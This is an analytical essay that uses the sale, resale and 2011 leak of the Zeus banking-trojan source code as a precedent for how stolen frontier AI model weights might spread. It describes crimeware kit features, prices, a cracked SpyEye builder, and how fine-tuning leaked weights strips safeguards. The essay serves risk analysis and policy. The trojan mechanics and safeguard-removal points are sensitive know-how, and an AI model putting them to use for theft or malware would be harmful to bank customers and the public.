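# Resale of leaked malware source code as a precedent for the spread of stolen AI model weights

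## What is being compared, and the argument from precedent

Malware source code is the human-readable text of a malicious program. Its writers usually guard it, because anyone with a copy can make new versions of the program. Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. AI companies often guard them for a similar reason, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. In 2010 and 2011, the source code of Zeus, then the leading tool for online bank theft, passed from its author to a rival, was then offered for resale, and finally became available to anyone who wanted it. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, might one day spread the same way. The strength of the precedent depends on how similar weights are to source code, and on exactly what happened to the Zeus code.

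### The malware side

Zeus is a banking trojan, malware that hides on a victim's computer and steals bank logins or alters banking sessions. It runs inside the browser, where it copies whatever the victim types on the bank's website and can rewrite the page. *ZeuS Banking Trojan Report* (Stevens and Jackson, 2010) shows one bank's login page on a clean computer and on an infected one, where it has three extra fields for information beyond the username and password. *Configuring Zeus* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2017), a study of criminal forums, describes page changes that moved money out of the account and then showed the victim a false balance.

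The trojan sends the data it collects to a command-and-control server, which the criminal also uses to give orders to the infected computers. The US Department of Justice (2014) described the same arrangement for SpyEye, a competitor of Zeus. A botnet is a group of infected computers controlled by one operator. Stevens and Jackson looked at a small Zeus botnet that had only 1,827 computers but had logged more than 550,000 reports of captured data.

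Malware reaches the victim's machine as a compiled program. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor, losing much of what made the text readable. An analyst can work backwards from the compiled version, but this is slow. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), who spent two years gathering the source code of 456 malware samples for *The MalSource Dataset*, note that malware normally circulates in compiled form and that its source becomes available only occasionally.

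Criminals who bought Zeus got a kit for building trojans, but not the source code. *Understanding and Mitigating Banking Trojans* (Grammatikakis, Koufos and colleagues, 2021) describes the kit as a builder and the files for the server. The buyer wrote a configuration file that listed the websites to target and the data to take. The builder encrypted that file and produced a trojan containing the file's web address and decryption key. Zeus's author kept a good deal of control. Stevens and Jackson report that the 2010 builder ran on only one computer, with a key that the author issued for that machine.

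A builder can produce any number of trojans, but only of the design its author chose. Someone who has the source code can repair and extend the program, remove the copy protection and start selling a rival kit.

Much of this trade takes place on underground forums, message boards where members advertise under pseudonyms. Buyers are dealing with criminals and can't enforce a sale in court, so they usually rely on escrow. A trusted member or a moderator takes the buyer's payment and, as Recorded Future (2020) explains, passes it to the seller only when the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. Hutchings and Clayton found one advertisement, for a ready-to-use Zeus installation at $250, that ended with "ESCROW WELCOMED".

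Escrow doesn't make these markets honest. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) read 491 threads from the forum exploit.in about crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus software. The forum had escrow, security deposits, guarantors and reputation scores, but some experienced members still thought most crypter sellers were scammers or below an acceptable standard. One seller rented out a builder for $600 a month and later offered the full source code for $2,000. Access to a builder and possession of its source code are separate goods, and it matters a lot which one a buyer has.

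### The AI side

A neural network is, roughly, a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes them as the learned parameters that encode a model's capabilities. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Most of the difficulty lies in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

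Most people who use a frontier model never hold its weights. They use a closed model, which runs on computers the company controls. They send it questions over the internet and receive only the answers. The company can monitor what people ask, block some requests, close accounts and replace the model at any time. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those powers by publishing the weights for download. Users can then run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this makes safeguards much easier to remove.

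A thief with stolen model weights would be in roughly the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, except that the developer would not have prepared the stolen model for release.

Weights don't correspond neatly to any of the malware files. Nobody can see how a model works simply by reading its weights, which makes them like a compiled program, but the holder can change what the model does by fine-tuning it and pass on the changed version, as with source code. A programmer who reads the Zeus source code learns how to build a banking trojan, whereas someone with a model's weights learns rather little about how to train the next model, because the weights don't include the training data, the training code or the engineers' experience.

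AI companies also have ordinary source code, and a leak of it is easy to confuse with a leak of weights. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of the harness for Claude Code, its programming assistant. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and tasks. The security company Trend Micro reports that copies spread across thousands of public code repositories within hours, and that Anthropic sent takedown notices. But the harness does not contain the model's weights, so nobody who downloaded it could run Claude without Anthropic's servers.

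### The argument

What follows is a reconstruction, assembled from things that writers on malware and writers on AI policy have said separately.

1. The skill of a few people was embodied in a file that can be copied.
2. Once the file had left its author, nobody could stop further copying.
3. People who could not have written the program used it, changed it and resold it, and harm grew.
4. The weights of a frontier model are such a file.

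Therefore stolen or leaked weights would spread in the same way.

The AI half of the argument is some years old. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls it the proliferation problem, in which people with access to a dangerous model can misuse it or give it to others who will, and a model can spread through theft as well as open release. *Certified Safe* (2024) states premise 4 very strongly. It describes weights as essentially a single computer file, and access to them as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the cost of training.

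None of the premises is silly. Each could still be false, or true only in a weaker form than the conclusion needs.

**Premise 1** fails to the extent that the skill stayed with the people who wrote the malware. There is decent evidence that few people wrote Zeus. Hutchings and Clayton cite an analysis that attributes most of the code to one author, with help on some modules, and Grammatikakis and colleagues report a finding of two developers. Zeus was also a substantial piece of work. Calleja and colleagues counted 61,752 lines in 249 files and estimated 18.1 months of development. They got that estimate from a standard formula that converts lines of code into effort, not from any record of the work. With its usual settings for small projects, the formula also implies a team of about ten, which doesn't fit the evidence of one or two main developers, so the 18.1 months is better treated as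 a measure of size.

But people who had the file could not always use it. Hutchings and Clayton say that getting results from Zeus still took "skill and experience". In one forum post in their study, a user with the leaked source code had infected a computer but couldn't get it to appear in the control panel, and asked for help. If most recipients had similar trouble, the file supplied less of the necessary skill than premise 1 suggests. Some criminal products also lose their value quickly without upkeep. Jeannot and colleagues found that crypter sellers renewed the part that evades antivirus every day or two, so a month-old copy would be of very little use.

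**Premise 2**, that nobody could stop the spread, looks like the safest of the four because files are so easy to copy, but it applies only once many people have the file. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this situation for published weights: users can copy, modify and redistribute them without the developer seeing it, and the developer cannot withdraw access. A thief who wants an advantage over rivals, however, has a strong reason not to share the file. It would count against the premise if private holders of valuable source code often kept it private for years, or if takedowns kept copies away from most of the people who wanted them. According to Bengio and colleagues, hosting sites can remove a model and put off many casual users, but a motivated person will still find a copy.

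The cases available to study are also mostly ones where the code got out, because source code that someone stole and kept private leaves no public trace. Calleja and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own collection, which lacks the more sophisticated malware from targeted attacks because its source never became public. Anyone who reasons from famous leaks will therefore tend to overestimate how often stolen files spread.

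Premise 3 contains two claims, and the second is much harder to establish. The first is that outsiders reused leaked code, which one can check by comparing programs, although shared code alone doesn't prove it. Calleja and colleagues found a good deal of shared code across malware families, mostly between programs written within one to four years of each other, and they note that this could mean a common author or a group of collaborators.

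Whether harm grew *because of the leak* is a separate question. When the Zeus code came out in May 2011, Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) predicted that malware writers would develop it further and that the threat might become bigger and more widespread. That was a reasonable forecast, but testing it requires knowing what would have happened without the leak. Zeus was already enormous two years earlier. Grammatikakis and colleagues cite 3.6 million infections in the United States in 2009. More derivatives (new malware made by changing a copy of the old) need not mean more theft, if the same criminals switched tools. The useful question is whether attacks increased once the source code became available, which Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues investigated in *Why Them?* (2014) using the instructions that Zeus operators sent to infected machines. If the number of attacks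 or targets stayed flat after the leak, that would be a serious problem for premise 3.

**Premise 4** extends the argument from malware to AI, and the two cases differ most plainly here. A trojan runs on the victim's ordinary PC. Although *Frontier AI Regulation* takes proliferation very seriously, it concedes in a footnote that using a frontier model tends to require advanced hardware, accessed through the cloud. If few people who obtained the weights could run them, the weights would be a copyable file but not "such a file" in the sense required for the argument.

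The equivalence in *Certified Safe* is also too strong. A company that has trained a model can train a better one next year, while a thief has only the stolen model, which will become outdated. That model may be enough for someone planning a single attack, but it is worth much less to someone who hopes to build a lasting business on the theft. Premise 4 would be stronger if people who could never have trained a frontier model proved good at adapting one and keeping it useful.

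### Theft, spread and added harm

Discussions of stolen weights often conflate the claims that someone can steal the weights, that the weights would then spread, and that the spread would add harm. The evidence for each claim is different, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the next.

Whether someone can steal the weights depends on the security of a small number of companies. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring at best, because a competent thief would keep the theft secret.

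Whether stolen weights spread depends on what the thief wants. The scenarios that most worry policy writers involve governments. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) plans for a foreign actor that steals the weights of a powerful model, and *Certified Safe* considers theft by a foreign state. Such a thief might do great damage with the model without ever sharing it, and a government would presumably guard a rival's best model about as closely as the rival did. A criminal who needed money might sell the weights, and an activist who wanted the model to be free might publish them. So governments, the attackers most likely to succeed, may also be the least likely to pass the weights on.

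The harm a leak adds has to be measured against what people can already get. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk, the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Early in 2026 they estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. On some tests the gap has been very small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, at its release in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. At least by that measure, leaking the closed model that month would have added little risk. Leaking a model far ahead of anything public could add much more. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of small increases in risk,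 each acceptable when judged alone, can add up to a large one.

Weights can also spread without theft, as they do whenever a developer publishes them, so open-weight models offer direct evidence about how people copy and adapt weights. Zeus offers evidence about spread and perhaps about harm, but very little about theft, because by the usual account its author sold the code to a competitor.

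## Crimeware kits: how Zeus and SpyEye were sold as products

Zeus was on sale for years before its source code leaked, and SpyEye went on sale around the start of 2010. Both were crimeware kits, malware packaged with a builder, a control panel and support so that buyers didn't need to program. Many people were therefore already using malware that only a few had the skill to write, and the harm they did before the leak is the baseline for judging what the leak added.

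### What came in the kit

Hutchings and Clayton explain that some settings in a Zeus buyer's configuration file were fixed when the builder ran, such as how often the trojan checked for updates. The buyer could change the others remotely, so he could switch a botnet from robbing one bank's customers to robbing another's without infecting more computers.

The file also held the web injects, the instructions the trojan used to change bank pages. Each inject had to fit its site, so a criminal who wanted to attack fifty banks had to write, buy or copy injects for all fifty.

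The control panel was a set of web pages that the buyer installed on a server. Stevens and Jackson show one that counted infected computers by country and Windows version. The operator could also use the panel to select particular machines, take screenshots of them or send them a new version of the trojan.

Upkeep was part of the product. According to Zeus's manual, the last part of its four-part version number counted small revisions that kept antivirus programs from recognising the trojan. Buyers also expected support. In October 2010, Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that forum members were complaining that they couldn't reach SpyEye's author for help. When SpyEye's author took over Zeus's customers that month, he promised them service on the same terms as before.

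### Prices and the licence

Stevens and Jackson listed what criminals were paying for Zeus in March 2010.

| Item | Price | What it gave the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Base kit, version 1.3.4 | $3,000–4,000 | The builder and server files |
| Backconnect | $1,500 | Transfers that appeared to come from the victim's own computer |
| Firefox form grabber | $2,000 | Whatever victims entered into forms in the Firefox browser |
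| Chat notifier | $500 | Stolen logins by instant message |
| Windows Vista and 7 support | $2,000 | Infection of computers newer than Windows XP |
| VNC module | $10,000 | Full remote control of the victim's computer |

Someone who bought everything would have paid about $20,000, half of it for the remote-control module. That module let the criminal work from the victim's own computer, which got around many of the bank's fraud checks, and even use a smartcard the victim had plugged in. The cheap chat notifier helped with banks that issued one-time codes. It alerted the criminal as soon as the victim logged in, so the criminal could get into the account while the session was still fresh.

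Other price reports vary widely. SonicWall's *Zeus Trojan Family* (2009) put the kit at about $700, while Hutchings and Clayton found an advertisement from the same year offering the builder for €3,500. *RSA Reports Price of Hacker Goods and Services* (Prince, 2010) listed Zeus at $3,000 and SpyEye at $1,000. Two months later, a Trend Micro researcher told Silicon Republic that SpyEye cost $100 to $200 and Zeus up to $10,000 (*Malware merger shows cyber crime business model*, 2010). Nearly all sources agreed that Zeus was the more expensive kit. Different versions and add-ons probably explain much of the variation, and buyers don't always pay the asking price.

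The one-computer licence protected those prices. When a buyer first ran the builder, it generated a code from the machine's hardware, which the buyer sent to the author to get the key. Stevens and Jackson had never seen this degree of control in malware before. The lock applied only to the builder, because the trojans it produced had to run on any victim's PC.

Criminals were actively trading an older version of Zeus, 1.2.7.19, with the Firefox form grabber already switched on, while Zeus's author charged $2,000 for that feature in the new version. Hutchings and Clayton compare this to "freemium" software, where a free basic edition attracts customers to the paid one. A criminal with very little money could therefore get a somewhat dated Zeus a year before the source code leaked. But forum users warned one another about backdoors in the public copies and about other criminals stealing their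 bots.

### What the buyer still had to arrange

Kit buyers had to arrange for the trojan to be installed on victims' computers. Some paid "pay-per-install" services to put it on thousands of machines, and others sent spam with fake invoices attached. In an interview for Malware Intelligence's *SpyEye Bot (Part two)* (2010), SpyEye's author said that he specialized, and sold neither infections nor the exploit packs used to get them.

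The buyer also needed a server that would stay online despite complaints. Criminals rented such servers from "bulletproof" hosting companies, at $87 to $179 a month in the price list that Prince reported, and up to $400 for some set-ups. At those rates, a year of hosting cost more than the SpyEye kit on the same list.

Configuring Zeus took skill. In 2008, a forum user who had obtained Zeus without a configuration file asked where to find one. Someone replied the same day with what looked like a list of web injects for 162 targets, mostly banks. The list also included WebMoney, a Russian payment service that many criminals used, so anyone who copied it unchanged could end up stealing from other criminals. Hutchings and Clayton conclude that criminals shared, sold, traded and stole configuration files. They also warn that experienced criminals may not have needed to ask questions on forums,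 in which case the posts make Zeus look harder to use than it was for the people who did most of the damage.

Transferring stolen money to their own accounts would have led the police to the thieves, so gangs recruited money mules, people who receive stolen funds and pass them on. In the United States these included overseas students who opened bank accounts with false identification. Even gangs with mules failed to collect a good part of what they tried to steal. Hutchings and Clayton cite a British group that used Zeus to attempt £4.2 million in thefts and succeeded with £2.8 million.

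Criminals who bought a kit no longer needed a programmer, but they still needed nearly everyone else involved in a bank theft. Premise 1 of the argument from precedent holds for the software, though much of the skill a theft required did not come with the kit.

### SpyEye, the cheaper rival

SpyEye's main author was Aleksandr Panin, a Russian who called himself Gribodemon, and it did not begin as a copy of Zeus. In February 2010, when he was charging $500 for it, Panin told Malware Intelligence that he had been programming for 12 to 13 hours a day over the last few months. If his account is roughly right, one determined person could produce a competitor to Zeus, the leading banking trojan, fairly quickly and without its source code.

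But Panin was advertising when he said this, and his product was incomplete because SpyEye could not yet rewrite bank pages in Internet Explorer or Firefox. He promised that feature soon and expected to charge at least $1,000 for a version with it. When he later received the Zeus code, he built many of its components into SpyEye, according to the Justice Department statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2016). The code was therefore useful even to someone who had written his own trojan. Still, he could have stayed in business without it, whereas a lone programmer has no prospect of training a frontier AI model from scratch.

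Krebs on Security reported that Zeus's author licensed his kit to private groups through several intermediaries. Stevens and Jackson thought that only he sold the newest version, but both accounts could be true if the intermediaries found the customers and he issued the keys. Panin, by contrast, dealt directly with buyers over forums and instant messages. His business partner, the Algerian Hamza Bendelladj, covered cybercrime forums with animated advertisements that called SpyEye the "Zeuskiller".

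The name referred to an actual feature. If SpyEye infected a computer that already had Zeus, it sent Zeus a removal command through its internal communication channel, then deleted the Zeus program file. Thieves had reason to want this because several botnets could infect the same computer, and two thieves could be after the same bank account.

SpyEye's sales were only relatively open. Panin advertised on invite-only forums, and Krebs on Security describes members of one exclusive forum urging him to raise the price so that fewer hackers could afford the kit. He replied that he might have to double it. People who already have a useful tool don't necessarily want others to have it, which is some evidence against the idea that such files spread by themselves.

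When a US court sentenced Panin and Bendelladj in April 2016, the Justice Department said there had been at least 150 customers and that prices ranged from $1,000 to $8,500, Finextra reported. An FBI agent testified that prices went as high as $10,000, according to DW.

The department's figures for the damage are much less consistent. The 2016 statement gave more than 50 million infected computers and losses of nearly $1 billion. A little over a year earlier, the department's case summary, *United States v. Aleksandr Andreevich Panin*, had given 1.4 million computers and $500 million. Panin had stopped selling SpyEye in 2011, so a 35-fold rise in infections between the two statements isn't believable, and they must have counted different things. The number of customers is more reliable, though it is a minimum.

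Those customers didn't make Panin especially rich. Trend Micro's *Why the SpyEye Conviction is a big deal* multiplied 150 clients by the lowest and highest prices and estimated sales of between $150,000 and $1,275,000. One client, known as "Soldier", reportedly made $3.2 million with SpyEye in six months, more than twice the highest estimate of Panin's sales to all his clients. Soldier was presumably among the most successful, and nobody has published figures for the typical buyer, who may well have earned nothing.

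### The "leak" that was a cracked builder

In August 2011 a French researcher who used the name Xyliton published a tutorial for removing the hardware lock from version 1.3.45 of the SpyEye builder. Following it took less than 15 minutes. *SpyEye Trojan Code Leak Likely to Promote Rapid Proliferation* (eWeek, 2011) reported in its opening that SpyEye's source code had been released, but the rest of the article describes a builder that anyone could now copy and run.

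Criminals could now make SpyEye trojans without paying Panin, and copies of the builder soon sold for as little as $95. But the criminals still lacked the source code, so they couldn't rewrite the parts that antivirus companies had learned to recognise. Panin's team had already released version 1.3.48, and the tutorial was not expected to work on later versions.

Buyers could still add some features to SpyEye without its source code. Krebs on Security (2011) quotes researchers at the security company RSA, who found that the builder came with a software development kit for plug-ins, small programs that add functions to a larger one. At least one outsider, James Bayliss, helped write a plug-in for stealing card data, according to Trend Micro's *SpyEye Malware Creator Sentenced*. Plug-ins let other programmers contribute while Panin kept the core code to himself.

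The same confusion surrounds Bendelladj. Krebs reports that his partnership with Panin collapsed after Bendelladj announced that he was releasing SpyEye's source code. But in the passage Krebs quotes from their memo, prosecutors accuse him only of having "cracked" SpyEye and made it available to people who hadn't paid. A count of source-code leaks should leave out cases like these unless somebody can show the code.

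Sean Bodmer, an analyst at the security company Damballa, told eWeek that SpyEye would now become a much larger threat than anything seen to date. There is little sign that it did. In January 2014 the Justice Department said SpyEye had become less effective once software makers added it to their removal tools. But it also cited industry information that SpyEye infections had compromised more than 10,000 bank accounts in 2013 alone, two years after Panin stopped selling it. Some of those infections may have come from paying customers rather than cracked copies, but either way SpyEye kept doing damage for quite a while with nobody improving it.

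A stolen AI model might stay useful for longer than a leaked trojan. Antivirus companies can update millions of computers to recognise an old trojan, but there is no equivalent way to make a copied model worse at what it does. It would still fall behind newer models, and defenders could repair the particular weaknesses it finds.

### Did cybercrime become a commodity?

Criminals could buy kits, infections and hosting, a development researchers call the commoditisation of cybercrime. If it had gone as far as people often assumed, anyone with some money could have assembled a criminal business from parts. Technical skill would no longer have been much of a barrier by 2011, and a leak of source code could have added little for ordinary criminals.

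Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, thought accounts of the underground economy were badly exaggerated. They looked at chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and criminal tools, and argued that these were markets for lemons, the economists' term for markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

Their argument starts from a standard model. Suppose the quality of the goods is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller will part with an item of quality *q* for any price above *q*, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*, so both sides could gain from trading any item. But the buyer doesn't know the quality. At any price *p*, sellers offer only items worth less than *p* to them. The average quality of those items is *p*/2, so a sensible buyer will pay no more than 0.75*p*. That is below the asking price at every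 *p*, so nothing sells.

The worst lemons on the chat channels came from "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio treat them as a tax on every honest deal, and illustrate it with made-up but plausible numbers. A stolen card number sells for $3.50 and would bring in $35 if it were good. If buyers insist on doubling their money, the $3.50 price implies that they expect $7 back on average, so four out of five cards on offer must be worthless. Criminals who work with the same trusted partners avoid the tax. Herley and Florêncio therefore argue that the serious money is in closed gangs, and that the open channels are left to beginners and the people who cheat them.

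Software is especially risky to buy in such a market because a kit may contain a hidden backdoor that sends the buyer's stolen data to someone else. After hackers cracked an early version of SpyEye in 2010, Panin boasted on a forum that the copy contained a backdoor and that he had now activated it, and he thanked the person responsible for completing his botnet. He may have been bluffing, but the people using that copy had no easy way to find out.

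Herley and Florêncio also objected to counting advertisements as income. The security company Symantec had valued the card numbers it saw for sale at $5.3 billion by assuming a $350 loss on each, although sellers were asking between 50 cents and $12. US prosecutors later made a similar calculation for Bendelladj, multiplying 200,000 stolen card numbers by an assumed $500 to reach $100 million.

Their case is nearly all theory, which weakens it. None of the studies they drew on had observed a completed sale of illicit goods, so they could not measure how common the rippers were.

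*Plug and Prey* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) uses evidence much closer to sales data. It draws on listings from eight anonymous online markets, including Silk Road and AlphaBay, between 2011 and 2017, and uses buyer feedback as a minimum count of purchases. A program trained on 1,500 hand-labelled listings sorted about 44,000 listings into categories such as malware, hosting and cash-out (turning stolen data into money).

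Criminals did buy from strangers on these markets. Cash-out goods brought in about $7.9 million, much of it from stolen card details, which Herley and Florêncio expected to suffer most from cheating, so the lemons argument doesn't hold for every open market. But that argument was about chat channels, which largely lacked the escrow and seller reputations that these markets had.

The size of the trade supports the sceptics. Criminals sold each other roughly $8 million of goods and services over six years, and malware accounted for just $57,598 of that. The researchers found no web injects for sale, even when they searched for them by name. They concluded that commoditisation is "spottier" than people had assumed. They also pointed out that the FBI put ransomware profits at over $1 billion for 2016. If newcomers could simply buy the parts of a ransomware business, profits like that should have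 drawn them in, and sales of the parts should have soared. Sales didn't soar, so something that money couldn't easily buy was still keeping people out.

That last inference depends on the assumption that newcomers would have shopped on these markets. Panin sold on private forums that the study didn't cover, and his 150 customers paid him at least $150,000, more than twice what the study found for malware on all eight markets together. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It is also what their theory predicts, since they expect standard goods to suit anonymous markets and complex or customised ones to be sold where buyer and seller can build trust.

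Banking trojans were that second kind of good, because buyers relied on the author for updates and help. Bendelladj vouched for Panin on the forum Darkode. *Go See a Specialist*, a follow-up by van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues (2020), found that the seller's profile predicted a product's success better than the product's features did. If these products were true commodities, it wouldn't matter much who sold them.

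Copied code comes with no author to update it or answer questions. Sales on the anonymous markets give some idea of what the code was worth without that support. One of the best-selling groups of botnet listings included Zeus source code, tutorials and ready-made set-ups. All of those sales came after the leak, when anyone could get the code for free. The whole botnet category took in $46,904 in six years.

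## Handover, resale and leak: how the Zeus source code left its author

Until the autumn of 2010, as far as outsiders could tell, only the author of Zeus had its source code. By early May 2011, anyone who knew where to look could download it for free. During those seven months, the author privately handed the code over to a successor he had chosen, other people then offered copies for resale, and finally the code leaked to the public.

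### A gift to a competitor

The author of Zeus called himself Slavik, among other names. *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), a paper that accompanied a joint talk by the FBI and two security companies, identifies him as Evgeniy Bogachev, whom the United States indicted in 2014.

On 11 October 2010 Aleksandr Panin, who wrote SpyEye, told members of an exclusive forum that he would look after Zeus from that day on. According to a translation published by Krebs on Security, he said he had received the source code free of charge so that people who had bought Zeus would still have technical support. He added that Slavik had stopped selling Zeus, had removed the code from his own computer and would soon be unreachable. Panin offered Zeus customers a 30% discount on SpyEye and said the two trojans would merge. Softpedia described the continued support as a condition of the gift.

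Slavik may have had reason to give Zeus to a competitor for free, though one reader commented under the Krebs article that he wasn't crazy enough to do that with his life's project. Zeus was bringing him trouble as well as money. Around the end of September, police in the United States, Britain and Ukraine had arrested dozens of people over Zeus thefts, and his many customers all expected help. In The Moscow Times' *Top Hacker 'Retires,' Experts Brace for His Return* (2010), Don Jackson of the security company SecureWorks said that Slavik had also made a show of stepping back in 2007 and 2008, and had carried on more discreetly each time. Jackson said he habitually pushed "high-maintenance, second-tier customers onto someone else", and thought he probably had a private client already.

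At this stage the evidence for the handover consisted of forum posts and rumours. Panin's message is the only source for the claim that Slavik deleted his copy, and Panin was recruiting customers when he wrote it. Finextra reported that fraudsters were debating whether the merger was real or SpyEye propaganda. Jackson had heard that Slavik announced his retirement through his main reseller, which makes it less likely that Panin invented the whole story. Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company McAfee suggested watching whether SpyEye quickly gained features borrowed from Zeus, which would mean that its author had the source code.

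### Zeus code inside SpyEye

*Revisiting the SpyEye/ZeuS Merger* (Krebs on Security, 2011) reports that the first supposed hybrid, which McAfee described on its blog, turned out to be a scam. Better evidence came in late January 2011, when Trend Micro found components of a new version of SpyEye. Another company, Seculert, published pictures of the new version's two control panels, one from each kit, which let customers of either kit keep working as they were used to.

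Analysts at the security company RSA then took the program apart and reported that a recent variant of SpyEye 1.3 contained an exact copy of part of the code that Zeus used to alter web pages (RSA, 2011).

Panin acknowledged that he had copied Zeus's mechanism for altering web pages almost unchanged. The old SpyEye could alter a page only while the browser was downloading it. Browsers keep copies of pages in a cache to avoid downloading them again, so SpyEye deleted the cache after every injection to force a fresh download, as Softpedia explains. Zeus was more reliable because it could alter the cached copies too.

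RSA's finding is the best evidence for the handover, because it comes from examining the program and doesn't depend on what anyone said about it. It also passes Alperovitch's test. A skilled programmer could perhaps have copied one routine from a compiled trojan, but that would be a strange explanation when Panin was openly saying that he had the source code. The match doesn't show the terms of the deal. Even in 2016, the Justice Department said only that Panin "allegedly received" the code and the rights to sell Zeus. Its statement, which Krebs on Security quotes, puts the transfer in November 2010, a month after Panin's forum post.

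RSA expected the old Zeus to fall out of use as criminals moved to SpyEye, which came with support and upgrades. When RSA made that forecast, someone else was already advertising the Zeus source code.

### Copies for sale

On 4 February 2011, Krebs on Security (2011) published a screenshot of a forum advertisement for the full source code of Zeus version 2.0.8.9, the latest then on sale. The seller had joined the forum in June 2009 and had 18 positive reputation points and no negative ones. He wanted to be paid through the forum's escrow service in Liberty Reserve, a virtual currency with irreversible transfers.

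Krebs thought the offer was probably genuine, but several of his readers disagreed. One objected that the advertisement was in the forum's "unverified" section, and others called the seller a known cheat. Another reader said he had known the seller for two years and believed him. Krebs replied that nobody who used the forum's escrow service would be cheated.

Escrow is a fair answer to the worry about fakes, but it can't stop a seller from selling the same file again the next day. Slavik had solved a similar problem for the Zeus kit by locking each builder to one computer, but source code has no such lock. A buyer's copy of the source code could therefore lose most of its resale value within a week.

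Krebs's unnamed sources believed that this seller might have bought the code from Slavik, who also gave it to his successor, Panin. If they were right, Slavik let the code go twice, and the buyer was now reselling it. Nobody has produced better evidence of this sale than the sources' belief.

In March a seller called IOO offered the full source code "for cheap price", adding that he did not sell "bins", meaning compiled programs. Finextra's *Cybercrook peddles Zeus source code* reproduces the message, which came with a picture of some of the code. Peter Kruse of the Danish security company CSIS, who found the advertisement, says in iTnews' *Is Zeus source code for sale?* that he could not verify the various sellers' claims, but that the picture might prove that IOO had parts of the code. Rik Ferguson of Trend Micro was more sceptical, since criminals often advertise things they don't have.

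The screenshot also included the name of a file, peinfector.cpp, which *ZeuS cybercrime cookbook on sale in underground forums* (Leyden, 2011) linked to Murofet, a variant of Zeus that was never on general sale. IOO may therefore have had some of the author's private work. But the ordinary version may have contained the same file, and the screenshot isn't enough to rule that out.

Soon many people were selling the code. Trend Micro reported, in a post that the forum user jamescv7 copied into *ZeuS Source Code Already in the Wild*, that people had been offering it on multiple forums for about two weeks, but often had only pieces of it. There were conflicting reports about whether important parts were missing. Then someone reportedly uploaded the code to a file-sharing site as a password-protected archive and posted the link on a malware forum. Help Net Security's *Cheap Zeus source code will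 generate more Trojan variants* quotes Amit Klein of the security company Trusteer as saying that potentially hundreds of people were sharing the file and that some groups were trying to crack the password by brute force.

### The leak

Over the weekend of 7 May, CSIS found the complete code in a zip archive on several underground forums. The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* reproduces the company's announcement. CSIS had compiled the code in its laboratory, and it worked "like a charm".

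Compiling the code mattered because earlier reports had described missing parts. Once CSIS had built a working trojan from the files, no one had to rely on a seller's reputation or a screenshot to judge whether the code was complete. Criminals soon confirmed the result by building new kits on the code, including Ice IX and Citadel.

In *Source code leaked for pricey ZeuS crimeware kit* (Goodin, 2011), Kruse said the code was in at least three places and was now permanently available to the masses. Before that, he said, it had been shared in very closed communities or bought by criminals with "significant funds". So he believed that some sales had gone through, but he gave no buyer, date or amount. *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware* (Rashid, 2011) added that people still had to know where to look. That excluded many casual users, but it hardly hindered criminals who already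 spent time on these forums.

### The $100,000 that nobody is known to have asked

Press accounts usually put the price of the Zeus source code at $100,000 or more. That figure was an estimate by Aviv Raff, Seculert's chief technology officer, whom Krebs had asked what the code might fetch. A fully equipped licence for one user cost up to $10,000, and Raff thought the seller could probably demand at least ten times as much for the source, since its buyer could sell licences to others or keep developing the trojan. The advertisement warned off members without plenty of money, but Krebs reported no asking price.

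Reports soon treated the $100,000 estimate as an actual price. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zeus source code for sale for $100,000* called it a "price tag", although it did explain where the figure came from. By spring, the magazine's *Cheap Zeus source code for sale* no longer gave that explanation. In it, Klein says his team had confirmed in early February that criminals were offering the code for $100,000. Trusteer may have seen a separate offer, but the date and the figure both match Krebs's article, and Klein's statement gives no seller or forum. He also urged people to download Trusteer's product. In May, Infosecurity Magazine's *Zeus source code* described a fall in price from $100,000 to $5,000 within a few weeks, and then to nothing.

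| Time | Figure | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010 | Up to $10,000 | Slavik's price for a fully equipped single-user licence, without source code |
| February 2011 | $100,000 or more | Raff's estimate of what the source code could fetch |
| After 4 February | About $7,000 | An anonymous comment under Krebs's article |
| Spring 2011 | $5,000 | Infosecurity Magazine's report of a fallen price, with no seller named |
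| May 2011 | Free | Copies that CSIS downloaded and compiled |

The last figure is certain. The two before it are each weakly supported, but they are close to each other and fit Klein's remark about "bargain basement prices". A fall from several thousand dollars to nothing is therefore quite believable. The larger fall from $100,000 depends on a price that may never have existed.

The price was bound to drop anyway, because someone who sells source code keeps a copy and the buyer becomes a competitor. If every holder sold one copy a week, one holder would become 1,024 after ten weeks. The real market was smaller, but a few rounds of resale are enough to push the price down. A lone seller can charge close to what the code would earn for the buyer. When there are two sellers, each would rather undercut the other than lose the sale, and because another copy costs nothing to make, they have no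 reason to stop before the price is nearly zero.

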